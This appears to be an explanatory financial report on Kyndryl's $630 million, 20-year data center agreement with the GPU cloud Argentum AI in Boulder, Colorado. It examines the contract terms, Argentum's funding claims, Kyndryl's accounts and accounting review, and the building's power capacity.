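# The $630 Million Data Center Agreement Between Kyndryl and Argentum AI

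## What Kyndryl and Argentum AI agreed

On 17 November 2026, Argentum AI and Kyndryl announced a 20-year data center agreement worth $630 million. Argentum is a young company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence, and Kyndryl is an IT services company that IBM spun off. Argentum is taking an initial 10 megawatts of capacity in a building that Kyndryl runs in Boulder, Colorado, and is installing Nvidia B300 systems there. The B300 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. It belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, and buyers usually get it in servers that hold eight.

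Little of the contract is public. Argentum AI (2026) called the deal a "collaboration" in the title of its press release, a word that leaves open who pays whom. *Argentum AI signs USD $630 million Kyndryl data deal* (Sugue, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The companies told the trade press that installation was already under way and that the building is a Tier III facility. The Uptime Institute, a data center standards body, defines Tier III sites as those where staff can maintain the power and cooling equipment without shutting down the computers.

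Sugue does not name the city, but Heltzell (2026) places the data center in Boulder, Colorado, in *Kyndryl inks $630M pact with Argentum for Boulder data center*, a report in the regional business publication BizWest. Baxtel's trade directory entry, *Kyndryl*, lists an operating Kyndryl data center at 6300 Diagonal Highway in Boulder, a former IBM site that went to Kyndryl in the spin-off. This is probably the data center covered by the agreement.

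### The two companies

Kyndryl designs, builds and manages large information systems for companies and public bodies and has customers in more than 60 countries. It took in $3.65 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Kyndryl CEO* (Kovar, 2026). Investors valued the company at roughly $3.6 billion on 4 November, two weeks before the announcement, according to *Kyndryl Stock Rockets as Earnings Beat* (International Business Times, 2026).

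Argentum's business has changed quickly. In September 2025 Argentum AI (2025) was promoting a "decentralized compute marketplace", where software would match each customer's job to an outside provider that could run it cheaply and reliably. By April 2026 the company was finding and equipping data center sites for others. Salivio (2026), in *Argentum AI picks Rafay for GPU software orchestration*, reported that these sites ranged from 10 to more than 100 megawatts, which puts Boulder at the bottom of the range. Rafay, the software supplier, called Argentum an "infrastructure broker" at the time and said Argentum planned to become a cloud provider itself.

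The Kyndryl agreement is part of that plan. Argentum now presents itself as a GPU cloud, a company that mainly rents out GPUs, which the press often calls a "neocloud". Such a company must spend heavily on chips before it can earn anything from them. Three weeks before the Kyndryl announcement, Sriram (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Neocloud firm Argentum AI in talks for $5 billion AI chip financing* that Argentum was negotiating with a large private credit firm, an investment fund that lends in place of a bank. The server maker Super Micro is one of Argentum's backers.

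### Who supplies what, and who pays

Argentum appears to be paying Kyndryl, although a headline in which Kyndryl "inks" a $630 million pact can sound as if Kyndryl were buying computing. According to Sugue, Kyndryl provides the space and runs the data center, while Argentum finances the GPU clusters (groups of linked servers), operates them and rents them to its own customers. Argentum also called itself the facility's "flagship anchor tenant", meaning the main tenant, whose rent supports the site's finances.

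The industry calls this kind of arrangement colocation. A company puts its own machines in someone else's data center and rents the space, power and cooling. In this agreement, the landlord looks after the electrical supply, the cooling and the premises, and the tenant is responsible for everything inside the racks.

Argentum then rents the machines to customers as bare metal, meaning that each customer gets whole physical servers that nobody else shares and installs its own software on them. Argentum said it wants to serve companies that build AI models, companies that run models for others, and ordinary enterprises. People and businesses would pay for an AI product, its maker would pay Argentum for servers, and Argentum would pay Kyndryl for the building and its own lenders for the chips. Argentum has long-term obligations, but it is unknown how long its rental income will last.

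Three months earlier, in August, IBM (2026) announced a multi-year, $240 million deal that divides the work differently. IBM is to install a large cluster of B300 systems on its own cloud for Together AI, a company that runs openly available AI models for customers. Together AI is paying for computers as well as the building around them, and if B300s lose value faster than expected, IBM could bear at least part of the loss. In the Boulder deal, according to the reported division of roles, the $630 million does not cover GPUs, and Argentum has to finance them separately. Whether Argentum will own the GPUs or lease them from a lender is not public.

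The Boulder systems are for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests, such as questions typed into a chatbot. GPUs in a data center compute the replies. Training is the earlier stage, in which developers produce the model by running very large amounts of data through it. A training run that loses power can restart from a saved copy and repeat some work, but when inference stops, the customer's product stops too, unless the customer has spare machines elsewhere. An inference tenant therefore has good reason to pay for a site that keeps running during maintenance.

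### The reasons each side gave

Andrew Sobko, Argentum's founder and chief executive, called the partnership "an important milestone" and spoke in general terms of growing demand from enterprises adopting AI. Argentum's more specific explanation, according to Sugue, is that the facility can deliver the power density that current GPU systems need, which will give customers faster access to inference capacity.

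Power density is the amount of electricity a building can deliver, and the heat it can remove, per rack of machines. Servers full of GPUs draw far more power than ordinary business servers, so a data center with plenty of empty floor may still be unable to host them. Sugue describes suitable buildings as a bottleneck for companies that want to expand AI services. If so, a tenant may accept a long commitment to get into an existing building rather than wait for a new one while expensive chips sit in storage.

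Jamie Rutledge, president of Kyndryl U.S., said the agreement would "put Kyndryl capacity to work in an innovative way". This suggests that Kyndryl wanted a tenant for spare space and power, rather than to build a new data center business around AI. Kovar's report on Kyndryl's earnings call of 4 November weakly supports that reading. In it, Martin Schroeter, the chief executive, talked about modernizing customers' systems, consulting, and customers' control over their own data, but the report doesn't mention renting space to GPU clouds. However, a news story about a call leaves things out, and companies often keep quiet about a deal they have yet to sign.

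Both executives were promoting the agreement. Their statements are good evidence of how the companies want others to see it, but much weaker evidence that the building is suitable for the machines or that the price is good for either party.

### What the two headline numbers measure

The $630 million is the total of all the payments the contract foresees over its whole term. GPU clouds and their landlords often announce deals this way. For example, *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*, from the law firm Davis Polk, puts a lease between Ionic Digital, a cryptocurrency miner, and Nscale, a GPU cloud, at about $2 billion of "contracted revenue" over ten years. Nscale did not pay the $2 billion on signing, and nothing suggests that Argentum has paid the $630 million.

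Spread evenly over 20 years, $630 million comes to $31.5 million a year. The total is more than a sixth of Kyndryl's market value in early November, while the yearly average is about 0.2% of its revenue at its recent pace. Later payments are also worth less than earlier ones, because money received sooner can earn a return. At an assumed discount rate of 8%, twenty equal yearly payments would be worth about $309 million at the start, roughly half the headline figure.

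Contract values can also be hard to compare because they cover different services. The Ionic lease is "triple net", which means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Kyndryl is providing data center operations under its agreement, so some of the $630 million presumably pays for staff and upkeep, while the Ionic total covers only the building.

The other headline number, 10 megawatts, measures capacity, which data center companies state in units of power because electricity and cooling, more than floor area, limit how many GPUs a building can hold. A megawatt is a million watts. The tenant cares about IT power, the electricity available to the computers, since cooling and electrical losses use up part of what a site draws from the grid. For example, Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives 8 gigawatts of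 IT capacity on a supply of 10 gigawatts for a data center that OpenAI is leasing.

Argentum and Kyndryl have not specified whether the 10 megawatts refers to IT power or the total supply. Colocation contracts normally count IT power, so Argentum can probably run 10 megawatts of machines. If the figure is the total supply, and Boulder has the same ratio of IT power to total power as Ohio, only 8 megawatts would reach the computers. Argentum would then have a fifth fewer GPUs generating revenue to cover the same bill.

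### What the companies have not disclosed

The companies gave no financial details beyond the agreement's total value and length. Several of the missing terms could considerably change what the $630 million figure means.

The payment schedule is unknown. Many long leases contain an escalator, a clause that raises the rent by a fixed percentage each year. With a 3% escalator, payments totaling $630 million would start at about $23.4 million in the first year and reach about $41.1 million in the twentieth. That would be easier on a young company at the start and harder later, when its first chips would be long obsolete. It is also unknown when payments begin. Argentum might owe full payments from the first day, or its payments might increase as it fills the racks.

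It is also not public whether the price includes electricity. Ten megawatts used continuously for a year comes to 87,600 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $7 million a year, more than a fifth of the average annual payment. If Kyndryl has to cover that bill, it keeps much less of the $630 million and bears the risk that electricity prices rise over two decades. If Argentum pays for power separately, occupying the building costs it more than $630 million.

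Guarantees matter because Argentum is new and the term is long. A landlord with doubts about a tenant can ask for a large deposit, a bank's letter of credit, or a promise from a stronger company to pay if the tenant cannot. Axios reported that Nvidia gave this kind of support to the Ohio data center by guaranteeing part of its financing. Sugue mentions no such backing for Boulder. Without any, Kyndryl would depend on Argentum's own resources and on its own ability to find another tenant quickly.

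The total paid also depends on exit rights. A 20-year agreement produces 20 years of payments only if neither side can leave early, or if leaving costs about as much as staying. If Argentum could leave after five years without a penalty, the firm commitment, at level payments, would be $157.5 million, a quarter of the announced total. Kyndryl might also have a right to take the space back. It would be ordinary for a commercial lease to include or omit either clause.

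Argentum did not identify its customers. It said that its technology supports widely used AI applications, which does not reveal who will rent the Boulder machines, for how long, or at what price. Argentum's ability to keep paying would depend more on the rent from those customers than on anything in the agreement with Kyndryl.

The companies also said they intend to expand their work together, but gave no target or date. Because the 10 megawatts are described as "initial," it is slightly unclear what the $630 million covers. The natural reading is that it pays for those 10 megawatts and that any expansion would cost extra. If the total already assumes some later growth, Argentum is paying less per megawatt than the announcement implies.

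## What Argentum AI has announced and what has been confirmed

Kyndryl is counting on 20 years of payments from Argentum AI, a private Chicago company that Andrew Sobko founded in 2025. Most public information about Argentum comes from its press releases, interviews with Sobko, and news stories that cite unnamed sources. By those accounts, it went from no revenue to more than $12 billion of signed contracts in about a year. There is much less evidence of the loans, machines and income that should follow from those contracts.

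### From marketplace to GPU cloud

Sobko had built several logistics marketplaces before he started Argentum as a marketplace for GPUs. He called it an "Airbnb for GPUs" in DefiLlama's *Argentum AI CEO on Building the ‘Airbnb of Compute’*. Auctions would match owners of idle GPUs with AI developers, and a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, would help verify the transactions.

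Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Banyan Ventures led Argentum AI's "pre-seed" round, the earliest stage of outside investment, according to DailyCoin's *Argentum AI Secures Funding for Distributed Compute Marketplace*. Sobko planned a digital token for buying computing time and wanted to work with GPU makers to bring second-hand chips to market.

A marketplace like this needs little capital because other people own the machines. If customers spend $10 million through it and it keeps a 10% commission, it earns $1 million, while the GPU owners bear the cost of buying the machines and the loss when they sit idle. A GPU cloud that owns its machines would collect the whole $10 million, but it must pay for chips, space and electricity even without customers. The marketplace mainly risks attracting too few buyers and sellers, while a GPU cloud can fail even with plenty of customers if its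 debts fall due faster than they pay.

Lenders also treat the two businesses differently. Fluidstack, another GPU cloud, rents out its own GPUs on two- to three-year contracts and collects 25% to 50% of the money up front. Sacra's *Fluidstack Uses GPU-Collateralized Financing* attributes Fluidstack's ability to borrow against its GPUs to that predictable income, which short marketplace rentals alone would not provide.

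Argentum seems to have changed course in early 2026. On 21 January, MEXC's *Argentum AI To Transform Global AI Compute With Decentralized Marketplace* (2026) still described a marketplace for idle GPUs in data centers and at Bitcoin miners. By early April, Argentum had become the broker that Salivio described. In a 12 May release, Argentum AI (2026) announced a new focus on financing, buying GPUs and developing data centers. Argentum had therefore been in its present business for less than a year when it made its 20-year agreement with Kyndryl.

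Sobko gave his reasons in a July interview with theCUBE (2026), the video arm of the technology news site SiliconANGLE. He said he had wanted to own as little as possible but came to believe that data center developers were short of money more than of power or chips. His own record is strongest in raising money, but he raised it for logistics companies, which is rather different from keeping thousands of GPUs running. A biography from DL Research credits him with raising over $200 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Brookfield, though it does not connect those investors with Argentum.

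### Signing customers before buying chips

Many GPU clouds buy chips and then look for customers, but Sobko says Argentum signs customers first. SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI's infrastructure race isn't silicon or power* (2026) describes the process. A customer signs a multi-year "take-or-pay" contract, which obliges it to pay a fixed price per GPU whether or not it uses the machines. It pays some of the money in advance, often 15% to 25%. Lenders then finance most of the remaining cost, secured by the GPUs and the customer's future payments.

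Salivio reported that Argentum puts each deployment into a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds a single project. The lender's claim normally covers only that project, so one project's failure need not bring down the rest of the business.

An invented example shows how little of its own money Argentum might need. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million and a customer agrees to pay $150 million to use it for five years. The customer pays 20%, or $30 million, in advance, a lender provides $60 million, and Argentum supplies the last $10 million. The customer then pays the remaining $120 million at $24 million a year. Repaying the loan over five years at 10% interest takes about $15.8 million of that, leaving about $8.2 million a year for the building, electricity, staff and profit.

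If the customer went bankrupt after two years, the project would still owe the lender about $39 million, secured by two-year-old chips. Argentum would have to find another customer quickly, probably at a different price.

Investors have compared this model to the financing of power plants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond the $7.8B in deals* (2026). A developer can borrow to build a power plant once a buyer has promised to take its electricity for many years. The comparison is reasonable, but the promise is reliable only if the buyer can pay. In October a person familiar with Argentum's borrowing plans told Sriram that the debt was for chips leased to customers without investment-grade ratings, meaning that credit rating agencies either consider them riskier or have not rated them. Take-or-pay terms would protect Argentum if a customer lost interest, but not if it ran out of money.

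Argentum also contracts out much of the operating work. Sobko told theCUBE that more than 15 companies help it manage clusters, under service commitments that match the ones Argentum makes to its customers. If a contractor lets a cluster fail, Argentum can try to recover from the contractor what it owes the customer. Sobko said this removed the operating risk "almost completely," which seems optimistic because a contractor may dispute the claim or be unable to pay, and the customer may leave in the meantime.

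It is hard to tell whether Boulder follows the customer-first model. "Every deployment begins with a signed contract," Sobko told SiliconANGLE in April. If that holds for Boulder, Argentum already has a customer there that has not been named. But the announcement listed kinds of customers that Argentum wants to serve, which suggests it may still be looking for one. Even if it has one, a contract of a few years would cover only the start of the 20-year agreement.

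Neither company has disclosed which legal entity signed the Boulder agreement. If it was a special-purpose vehicle with few assets, and Argentum gave no guarantee, Kyndryl might have no claim on Argentum's other earnings.

### The announced contracts

Before Boulder, Argentum's reported deals included three with large headline values. The table sets them beside the Kyndryl agreement.

| 2026 | Value | What it covers | Who pays whom | Overlap | Who confirmed it |
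|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | More than $1.5 billion | GPU capacity for unnamed customers | Apparently customers pay Argentum | Unknown; later totals may include it | No named customer |
| May | About $2.5 billion | A 300-megawatt site in Europe, with Boosteroid and DL Invest | Not disclosed | Probably the same site as the June deal | All three companies |
| June | About $7.8 billion | About 47,000 GB300 GPUs in a 300-megawatt project | Probably customers pay Argentum | Probably the same site as the May deal | Reported by Barron's; no customer confirmation found |
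| November | $630 million | 10 megawatts in Boulder | Apparently Argentum pays Kyndryl | None apparent | Both companies |

The May agreement is the best confirmed of the three earlier deals. It was with Boosteroid, which runs a cloud gaming service, and DL Invest, a property company that develops data centers in Central and Eastern Europe. The chief executives of both companies praised the partnership in the joint announcement, Boosteroid's *Argentum AI Signs $2.5 Billion, 300MW AI Data Center Agreement*, which is good evidence that the three companies signed some kind of agreement.

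The type of agreement they signed is less clear. Argentum is to install GPUs in a new data center that offers colocation, so some of the $2.5 billion may be rent that Argentum owes, as in Boulder. Boosteroid might also be paying Argentum for computing, or helping to run the site, since the announcement emphasizes Boosteroid's experience in 29 data centers. The companies also called the deal a "long-term framework", and framework agreements often set the terms for later orders without committing anyone to the full amount.

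The financial magazine Barron's reported the June figure. According to SiliconANGLE's account of that report the next day, Argentum had signed about $7.8 billion of agreements tied to roughly 47,000 GB300s, which combine GPUs of the B300's generation with Nvidia's own CPUs. The project was again 300 megawatts. The May announcement also mentioned GB300s and "tens of thousands" of GPUs, and Sriram later said Argentum's DL Invest data center was in Poland. The two announcements very probably concern the same Polish site.

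They could still be separate contracts, one for the building and another for the computers inside it. In that case the $2.5 billion might be a cost and the $7.8 billion income, and adding them would make no sense. If the June total already included the May agreement, adding them would count $2.5 billion twice.

A 300-megawatt site could plausibly house 47,000 GPUs, but they would not fill it. At roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment, they would need about 94 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30%, for a total of about 122 megawatts, which would leave most of the site free for later customers. If all 300 megawatts were IT power, the site could run about 150,000 GPUs. The headline capacity therefore appears to be the planned size of the whole site, of which the June agreements would use perhaps a third.

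Sobko's totals don't show how the deals fit together. The three earlier deals add up to about $11.8 billion, but in July, after all three, he put contracted revenue at "over" $10.5 billion. Some deals might overlap, or Argentum might not count all of them as revenue. But if the $7.8 billion is not revenue, the other two deals total only $4 billion, and Argentum would need at least $6.5 billion in unannounced contracts to reach his figure. This is the main reason to think that the June agreements are mostly for payments to Argentum.

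In the same interview, Sobko claimed a "pipeline" of $180 billion, which he expected to reach $300 billion by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Argentum targets the capital stack as the missing layer* (2026) also reported this. A pipeline consists of possible sales and can include every customer who has shown interest, none of whom has to buy anything. The $180 billion was about 17 times the value of the contracts Sobko said he had signed, so it is of little use for judging whether Argentum can pay its rent.

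Much of the detail about Argentum's contracts comes from SiliconANGLE and theCUBE, which are less independent of the company than a newspaper would be. Argentum was one of the sponsors of theCUBE's coverage of the conference where Sobko gave the July interview, though SiliconANGLE said sponsors had no editorial control. In June, SiliconANGLE cited unnamed sources who put Argentum's contracts above $10 billion, and told readers that the company would not confirm the full amount. Sobko gave a similar figure two weeks later, but this is weak support because the unnamed sources may have got their number from Argentum.

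### Super Micro's $100 million note

Super Micro's backing for Argentum reportedly includes a $100 million convertible note, a loan that Super Micro can exchange for Argentum shares. This lets Super Micro profit if the shares rise in value. If Argentum does badly, Super Micro can seek repayment instead, and would normally rank ahead of the shareholders, though often behind lenders that hold the GPUs as security. Startups like such notes partly because they can raise money without first agreeing on what the company is worth.

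A server maker can gain orders by lending to a company that buys servers. Super Micro's gross margin was 12.7% in the quarter to September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). At that margin, $1 billion of extra orders would earn it $127 million before operating costs, more than the full amount of the note. But if Argentum failed, Super Micro could lose both the loan and the future orders.

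This also makes the note weaker evidence of Argentum's quality than an investment from a fund with nothing to sell, because Super Micro might reasonably lend to a risky customer to make sales. The sum was small for Super Micro, at about 0.5% of one quarter's revenue, but it would cover a little over three years of Argentum's average payments in Boulder if Argentum spent it on nothing else.

Supermicro (2026), the company's unaudited results for the year to June 2026, does not list the note separately. It shows that the company spent $51.6 million on shares in other companies during the year, and that capital spending and investments together came to only $25 million in the final quarter. Barron's was already describing the company as a backer of Argentum in that quarter, so a $100 million cash payment by then should have produced larger figures.

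Super Micro may have paid in installments or after June, or supplied servers instead of cash. It might also have recorded the note under a broader heading, since $100 million is about 0.3% of its total assets and companies rarely list such a small item separately. The results therefore don't disprove the note, but they don't support the idea that Argentum had received $100 million in cash by the summer.

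### The $5 billion loan talks

The chips for Poland will cost far more than $100 million. In late October, two unnamed people told Sriram, a Reuters reporter, about the $5 billion loan talks. One of them supplied most of the detail, including the more than $12 billion in contracted revenue, and said the loan would pay for additional chips for the Polish data center.

The talks probably took place, since two people supported the central claim and Reuters does not publish such a story unless it believes its sources are in a position to know. The $12 billion figure is less certain because it comes from one person, who may have wanted Argentum to look creditworthy while it was seeking a loan. Sriram also noted that lenders had become more cautious about GPU clouds, which gives Argentum and its advisers more reason to advertise its strengths.

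There are no known reports that the loan has closed. Private lenders often complete deals without announcing them, and the talks became public only recently, so the lack of reports is not strong evidence that the deal failed. Even if the loan has closed, the money may be for Poland, in which case Argentum needs another way to pay for the B300s it is installing in Kyndryl's Boulder building.

In April Salivio reported that Blackstone, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs backed the vehicles that finance Argentum's deployments. But in May Kachwala reported for Reuters that Argentum was still "engaging with" financial institutions to arrange large-scale funding. In July Sobko said that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were leading a "road show", a series of meetings with possible investors. The banks may have agreed to help Argentum raise money without lending any of their own, which would fit all three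 accounts.

In October Argentum AI (2026) announced that Goldman Sachs was honoring Sobko as one of its exceptional entrepreneurs of the year. The award suggests that people at the bank think well of him, but it does not show that the bank has examined Argentum's contracts or financed them.

### Whether any cluster is running

In its announcements, Argentum does not identify any cluster already in service by location and customer. Sobko said in April that the company had "built a global footprint" of sites, but the published figures count power that Argentum can access through partners. Such access may mean only that a developer would be willing to rent Argentum the space. Salivio put the total at more than 3 gigawatts on 8 April, while SiliconANGLE put it at 2.4 gigawatts across 16 sites on 27 April.

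Argentum may have clusters running for customers who insist on secrecy, which is fairly common in this business. Those customers could provide the most useful evidence by confirming that the machines work and that they are paying for them. Argentum could also publish audited accounts, which would show how much of its contracted revenue it has collected. In the United States, a lender that takes equipment as security usually files a public notice of its claim, so a search of those records might reveal unannounced loans.

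For now, Boulder is the deployment with the clearest public evidence of progress. The site is in an existing building, a listed company has confirmed the agreement, and the two companies say installation has begun. The project is more concrete than the Polish one, though it is a thirtieth of the size. If the B300s enter service there, Boulder may be the first place where outsiders can see Argentum operating its own cluster.

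## What Kyndryl's accounts show

Argentum publishes no accounts, but Kyndryl, as a listed company, must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Although Kyndryl's latest annual report predates the Boulder agreement, it helps explain why the company had room for Argentum's machines and how much the rent is likely to matter.

### Why Kyndryl had space to let

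IBM created Kyndryl in November 2021 by spinning off the business that ran other companies' computer systems. Kyndryl took over buildings, customers and contracts from IBM, and many of the contracts made little profit. It has since renegotiated some and let others expire. In the year to March 2026, contracts from the IBM era brought in only 35% of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Kyndryl's revenue fell from $16.1 billion in the year to March 2024 to $15.1 billion two years later, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the SEC. US revenue fell by 12% over the same period, to $3.8 billion, mainly because low-margin contracts ended. When a customer leaves, the machines that served it are often no longer needed, which frees space and power in the data center.

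Kyndryl owned or leased about 9 million square feet in March 2026, including 3.6 million in the United States. It doesn't report data centers and offices separately, but the split can be crudely estimated from staff numbers. Only about 7,200 of its 72,000 employees work in the United States, so it has about 500 square feet per employee there, compared with about 83 elsewhere. Even at a generous 200 square feet per person, US offices would need only about 1.4 million square feet, leaving roughly 2.2 million for data centers. Some offices may be half empty, but the estimate suggests that Kyndryl has a lot of data center space for a company with so few American employees.

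Kyndryl has already given up some of the property and equipment it inherited. It took charges of $39 million in the year to March 2024 and $48 million the following year for assets it stopped using, including the cost of ending leases. It also paid about $70 million toward leased assets it no longer used.

Customers' moves to public clouds probably freed more room. Kyndryl earns fees for moving customers' systems to "hyperscalers", giant cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, and for managing them there. Those systems then run in the hyperscalers' data centers. In February, Martin Schroeter said this revenue had grown from essentially nothing at the spin-off to nearly $2 billion a year, while Kyndryl's annual spending with IBM had halved from nearly $4 billion, according to CRN's *Kyndryl Stock Falls 55 Percent Following SEC Document Request*.

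Kyndryl's shift toward cloud work continued in the quarter to September 2026. Revenue from work connected with other companies' clouds rose 27.2% to more than $550 million, according to International Business Times' *Kyndryl Stock Rockets as Earnings Beat, Strong Signings and Reaffirmed Outlook* (2026). That was about 15% of total revenue, which fell 1.9% to $3.65 billion. US revenue grew 9%, though a third of that growth came from settling a commercial matter. Consulting and cloud work can grow without filling any of Kyndryl's own data center space.

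Kyndryl's accounts don't prove that the Boulder space was empty. The annual report gives no occupancy figures for individual data centers, and Kyndryl may have moved other customers to make room. But the company's recent history fits Jamie Rutledge's remark about putting capacity to work.

Letting the Boulder space for 20 years also has a drawback, because Kyndryl might have filled some of it with private-cloud customers, who would buy its services as well. Schroeter said in February that demand for private clouds, which serve a single customer, was recovering because of AI, security and concerns about control over data. Kyndryl apparently preferred a long commitment from Argentum to waiting for such customers.

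Renting space to AI companies doesn't seem to be an established business for Kyndryl. Its annual report describes six service areas, from mainframes to cybersecurity, and data center rental is not among them. Sugue mentions no other AI tenant, and Rutledge called the agreement "a unique opportunity", which sounds more like a single deal than a program. However, Argentum calls itself an anchor tenant, and anchor tenants usually have smaller neighbors, so Kyndryl may be able to rent out more space in Boulder. It might also repeat the arrangement at other American sites, if they have enough power.

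### The size of the deal

The agreement looks much larger beside Kyndryl's new contracts than beside its revenue. The table assumes that Argentum pays the same amount every year.

| Measure | Kyndryl's total | Argentum deal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to March 2026 | $15.1 billion | $31.5 million a year | 0.2% |
| US revenue, year to March 2026 | $3.8 billion | $31.5 million a year | 0.8% |
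| Contracts signed, year to September 2026 | $15.5 billion | $630 million | 4% |
| Expected adjusted pretax income, year to March 2027 | $600 million to $700 million | At most $31.5 million a year | At most about 5% |

The difference comes from the length of the agreement. Kyndryl's customer contracts last a little over five years on average. Spread over five years, $15.5 billion of new contracts would bring in about $3.1 billion a year, and Argentum's payments would add only about 1% to that. A five-year contract worth $630 million would bring in $126 million a year, four times the annual revenue from the Boulder deal.

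The Argentum agreement is still one of Kyndryl's bigger contracts by total value. Kyndryl signed 43 contracts worth more than $50 million in the year to September, and its largest since the spin-off was worth $1.8 billion. The agreement's annual value is modest, though. Kyndryl's five largest customers together provide about a tenth of its revenue, an average of roughly $300 million a year each, which is nearly ten times what Argentum would pay.

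The effect on profit could be larger than the effect on revenue. Kyndryl normally spends about 78 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering its services, but a landlord with empty space already pays much of the building's cost, so more of the rent becomes profit. Kyndryl (2026) gave the profit forecast in the table with its results for the quarter to June. "Adjusted" means the forecast leaves out certain costs, such as employees' share awards.

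Only part of Argentum's payments will be profit, because Kyndryl has to pay for operating staff and upkeep, and possibly for electricity and new cooling equipment. If half of the $31.5 million were profit, it would add between 2% and 3% to the income Kyndryl expects this year, which would help but not change the company's prospects much.

### Signings, revenue and cash

Kyndryl calls the value of new contracts "signings", which it defines as an initial estimate of what the customer has committed to pay. No outside standard governs the calculation. Kyndryl considers how long the contract lasts and what the customer would owe for leaving early, so it might count much less than $630 million for this agreement if Argentum could leave cheaply.

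The $15.5 billion covers a period that ended before the Boulder announcement. Kyndryl will probably report its signings for the following quarter in February 2027, and that figure may include the deal. Even then, a company-wide total would show little about a single contract.

Kyndryl records revenue later, as it provides what it has promised, and receives cash when the customer pays. Under US accounting rules, the landlord in an ordinary long lease generally spreads fixed rent evenly over the term, even if the payments rise each year. The landlord keeps the building on its balance sheet and continues to depreciate it, recording part of the building's cost as an expense each year.

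With a 3% escalator, for example, Kyndryl would record $31.5 million of revenue in the first year but receive only about $23.4 million. It would record the $8.1 million difference as an asset, because it expects to collect the money later. That asset would grow for ten years, to about $46 million, before the annual payments exceeded the annual revenue. If Argentum failed at that point, Kyndryl would lose the future rent and have to write off $46 million that it had already reported as revenue.

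The rules offer some protection against this. A landlord can spread the rent evenly only if it considers the tenant likely to pay. Otherwise, it can't record more revenue than the cash it has received. It is difficult to judge whether a tenant as young as Argentum is likely to pay.

Kyndryl might also have to account for the deal differently. If Argentum does not control a particular space, the contract may count as a service instead of a lease. If the lease covers most of the building's remaining useful life, Kyndryl may have to treat it more like a sale, which can mean reporting profit earlier. These classifications affect when Kyndryl reports income, but not how much Argentum pays.

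### The accounting review of 2026

The difference between reported performance and cash caused Kyndryl serious trouble this year. On 9 February, the company disclosed that the SEC's enforcement division had asked it for documents about its cash management, its related disclosures and its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep financial reporting reliable. The requests were voluntary, and Kyndryl said it was cooperating.

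The audit committee of Kyndryl's board began its own review of how the company presented adjusted free cash flow, according to *At IBM spinoff Kyndryl, the stock dives 50% after an accounting probe* (Estrada, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying its running costs and buying equipment. David Wyshner, the chief financial officer, and Edward Sebold, the general counsel, left with immediate effect.

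Kyndryl's shares fell 55% in one day, from $23.60 to $10.59. Kyndryl also reported disappointing revenue that day, so the accounting news may not explain the whole fall. Estrada thought investors worried more about how the company was run than about its business performance, which seems likely given the size of the drop.

About a week later, Kyndryl filed its delayed quarterly report and disclosed material weaknesses, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. A material weakness is a flaw in internal controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The weaknesses concerned Kyndryl's disclosures, including those about its practice of delaying payments to suppliers from one quarter to the next. Kyndryl also amended its annual report for the year to March 2025 to include its auditor's finding that its internal controls had not been effective. It did not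 restate the financial results it had already published.

Those two facts are compatible. Suppose Kyndryl owes a supplier $100 million at the end of September and waits until early October to pay. Its cash flow for the September quarter is $100 million higher than if it had paid on time. Its profit is the same, and the unpaid bill still appears among its debts. The late payment reduces the next quarter's cash flow by $100 million, unless Kyndryl offsets it by delaying other bills. Every figure can be correct and still give investors too favorable an impression of how much cash the business produces.

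Kyndryl now describes these practices more fully. It says it has sometimes paid suppliers later than their terms allowed. It also gets cash sooner by selling customers' unpaid invoices to financial institutions, which brought in $2.4 billion in the year to March 2026.

The SEC's investigation was still open when Kyndryl published its annual report, and the company said it could not predict the outcome. In August, it still listed fixing its material weaknesses among its risks. Investors are also suing. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm seeking clients for the case, said the class action covered people who bought Kyndryl securities between August 2024 and 9 February 2026. The lawsuit does not establish that Kyndryl misled anyone. By 4 November, the shares had recovered to $16.34, still well below their price before the disclosure.

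Kyndryl has good reason to want steady rent after such a year. Its free cash flow was negative $401 million in the quarter to June, partly because of the timing of software payments, though it expects free cash flow of $400 million to $500 million for the full year. It also borrowed $1 billion in February and had another $700 million of debt due in October. Argentum's average payment would equal 6% to 8% of the free cash flow Kyndryl expects this year, before the costs of serving Argentum. If Argentum paid on time, the money would be useful mainly because it would arrive regularly without Kyndryl having to win new customers or delay paying its bills.

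No evidence links the SEC's inquiry to the Boulder agreement, which Kyndryl announced nine months after disclosing the document requests. The known weaknesses concern disclosure and payments to suppliers, not rent from tenants. Still, they are a reason to check how quickly a contract's announced value turns into cash. That may be hard to do for Boulder, because Kyndryl may never separately report a sum as small as $31.5 million a year.

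## What 10 megawatts in the Boulder building can hold

Kyndryl probably had spare floor space in Boulder, but it may not have had enough power and cooling for Argentum's machines. Argentum can run about 5,200 B300s if it gets 10 megawatts for IT equipment alone, or about 4,000 if the 10 megawatts also has to run the cooling in a reasonably efficient building. IBM fitted out the most likely building in 2008 for ordinary business computers, and neither Kyndryl nor Argentum has published how much power the building can deliver today.

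### The IBM building on Diagonal Highway

The data center at 6300 Diagonal Highway matches one that IBM opened on its Boulder campus in June 2008. World of Print's *IBM Opens Its Greenest Data Center in North America* (2008) listed the IBM center at 115,000 square feet, including 70,000 of raised floor, which lets cold air and cables run beneath the machines. Baxtel gives the same two figures for Kyndryl's site.

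IBM converted an office building into the data center. In 2007 IBM said it was expanding in Boulder partly to meet its commitments under a $480 million, five-year agreement with a new customer. The data center opened with 16 clients, including the insurer The Hartford, according to *IBM opens 'green' data center on Boulder campus* (Wood, 2008). GlobeSt (2008) described the Boulder site as a backup for The Hartford's main data center in Connecticut.

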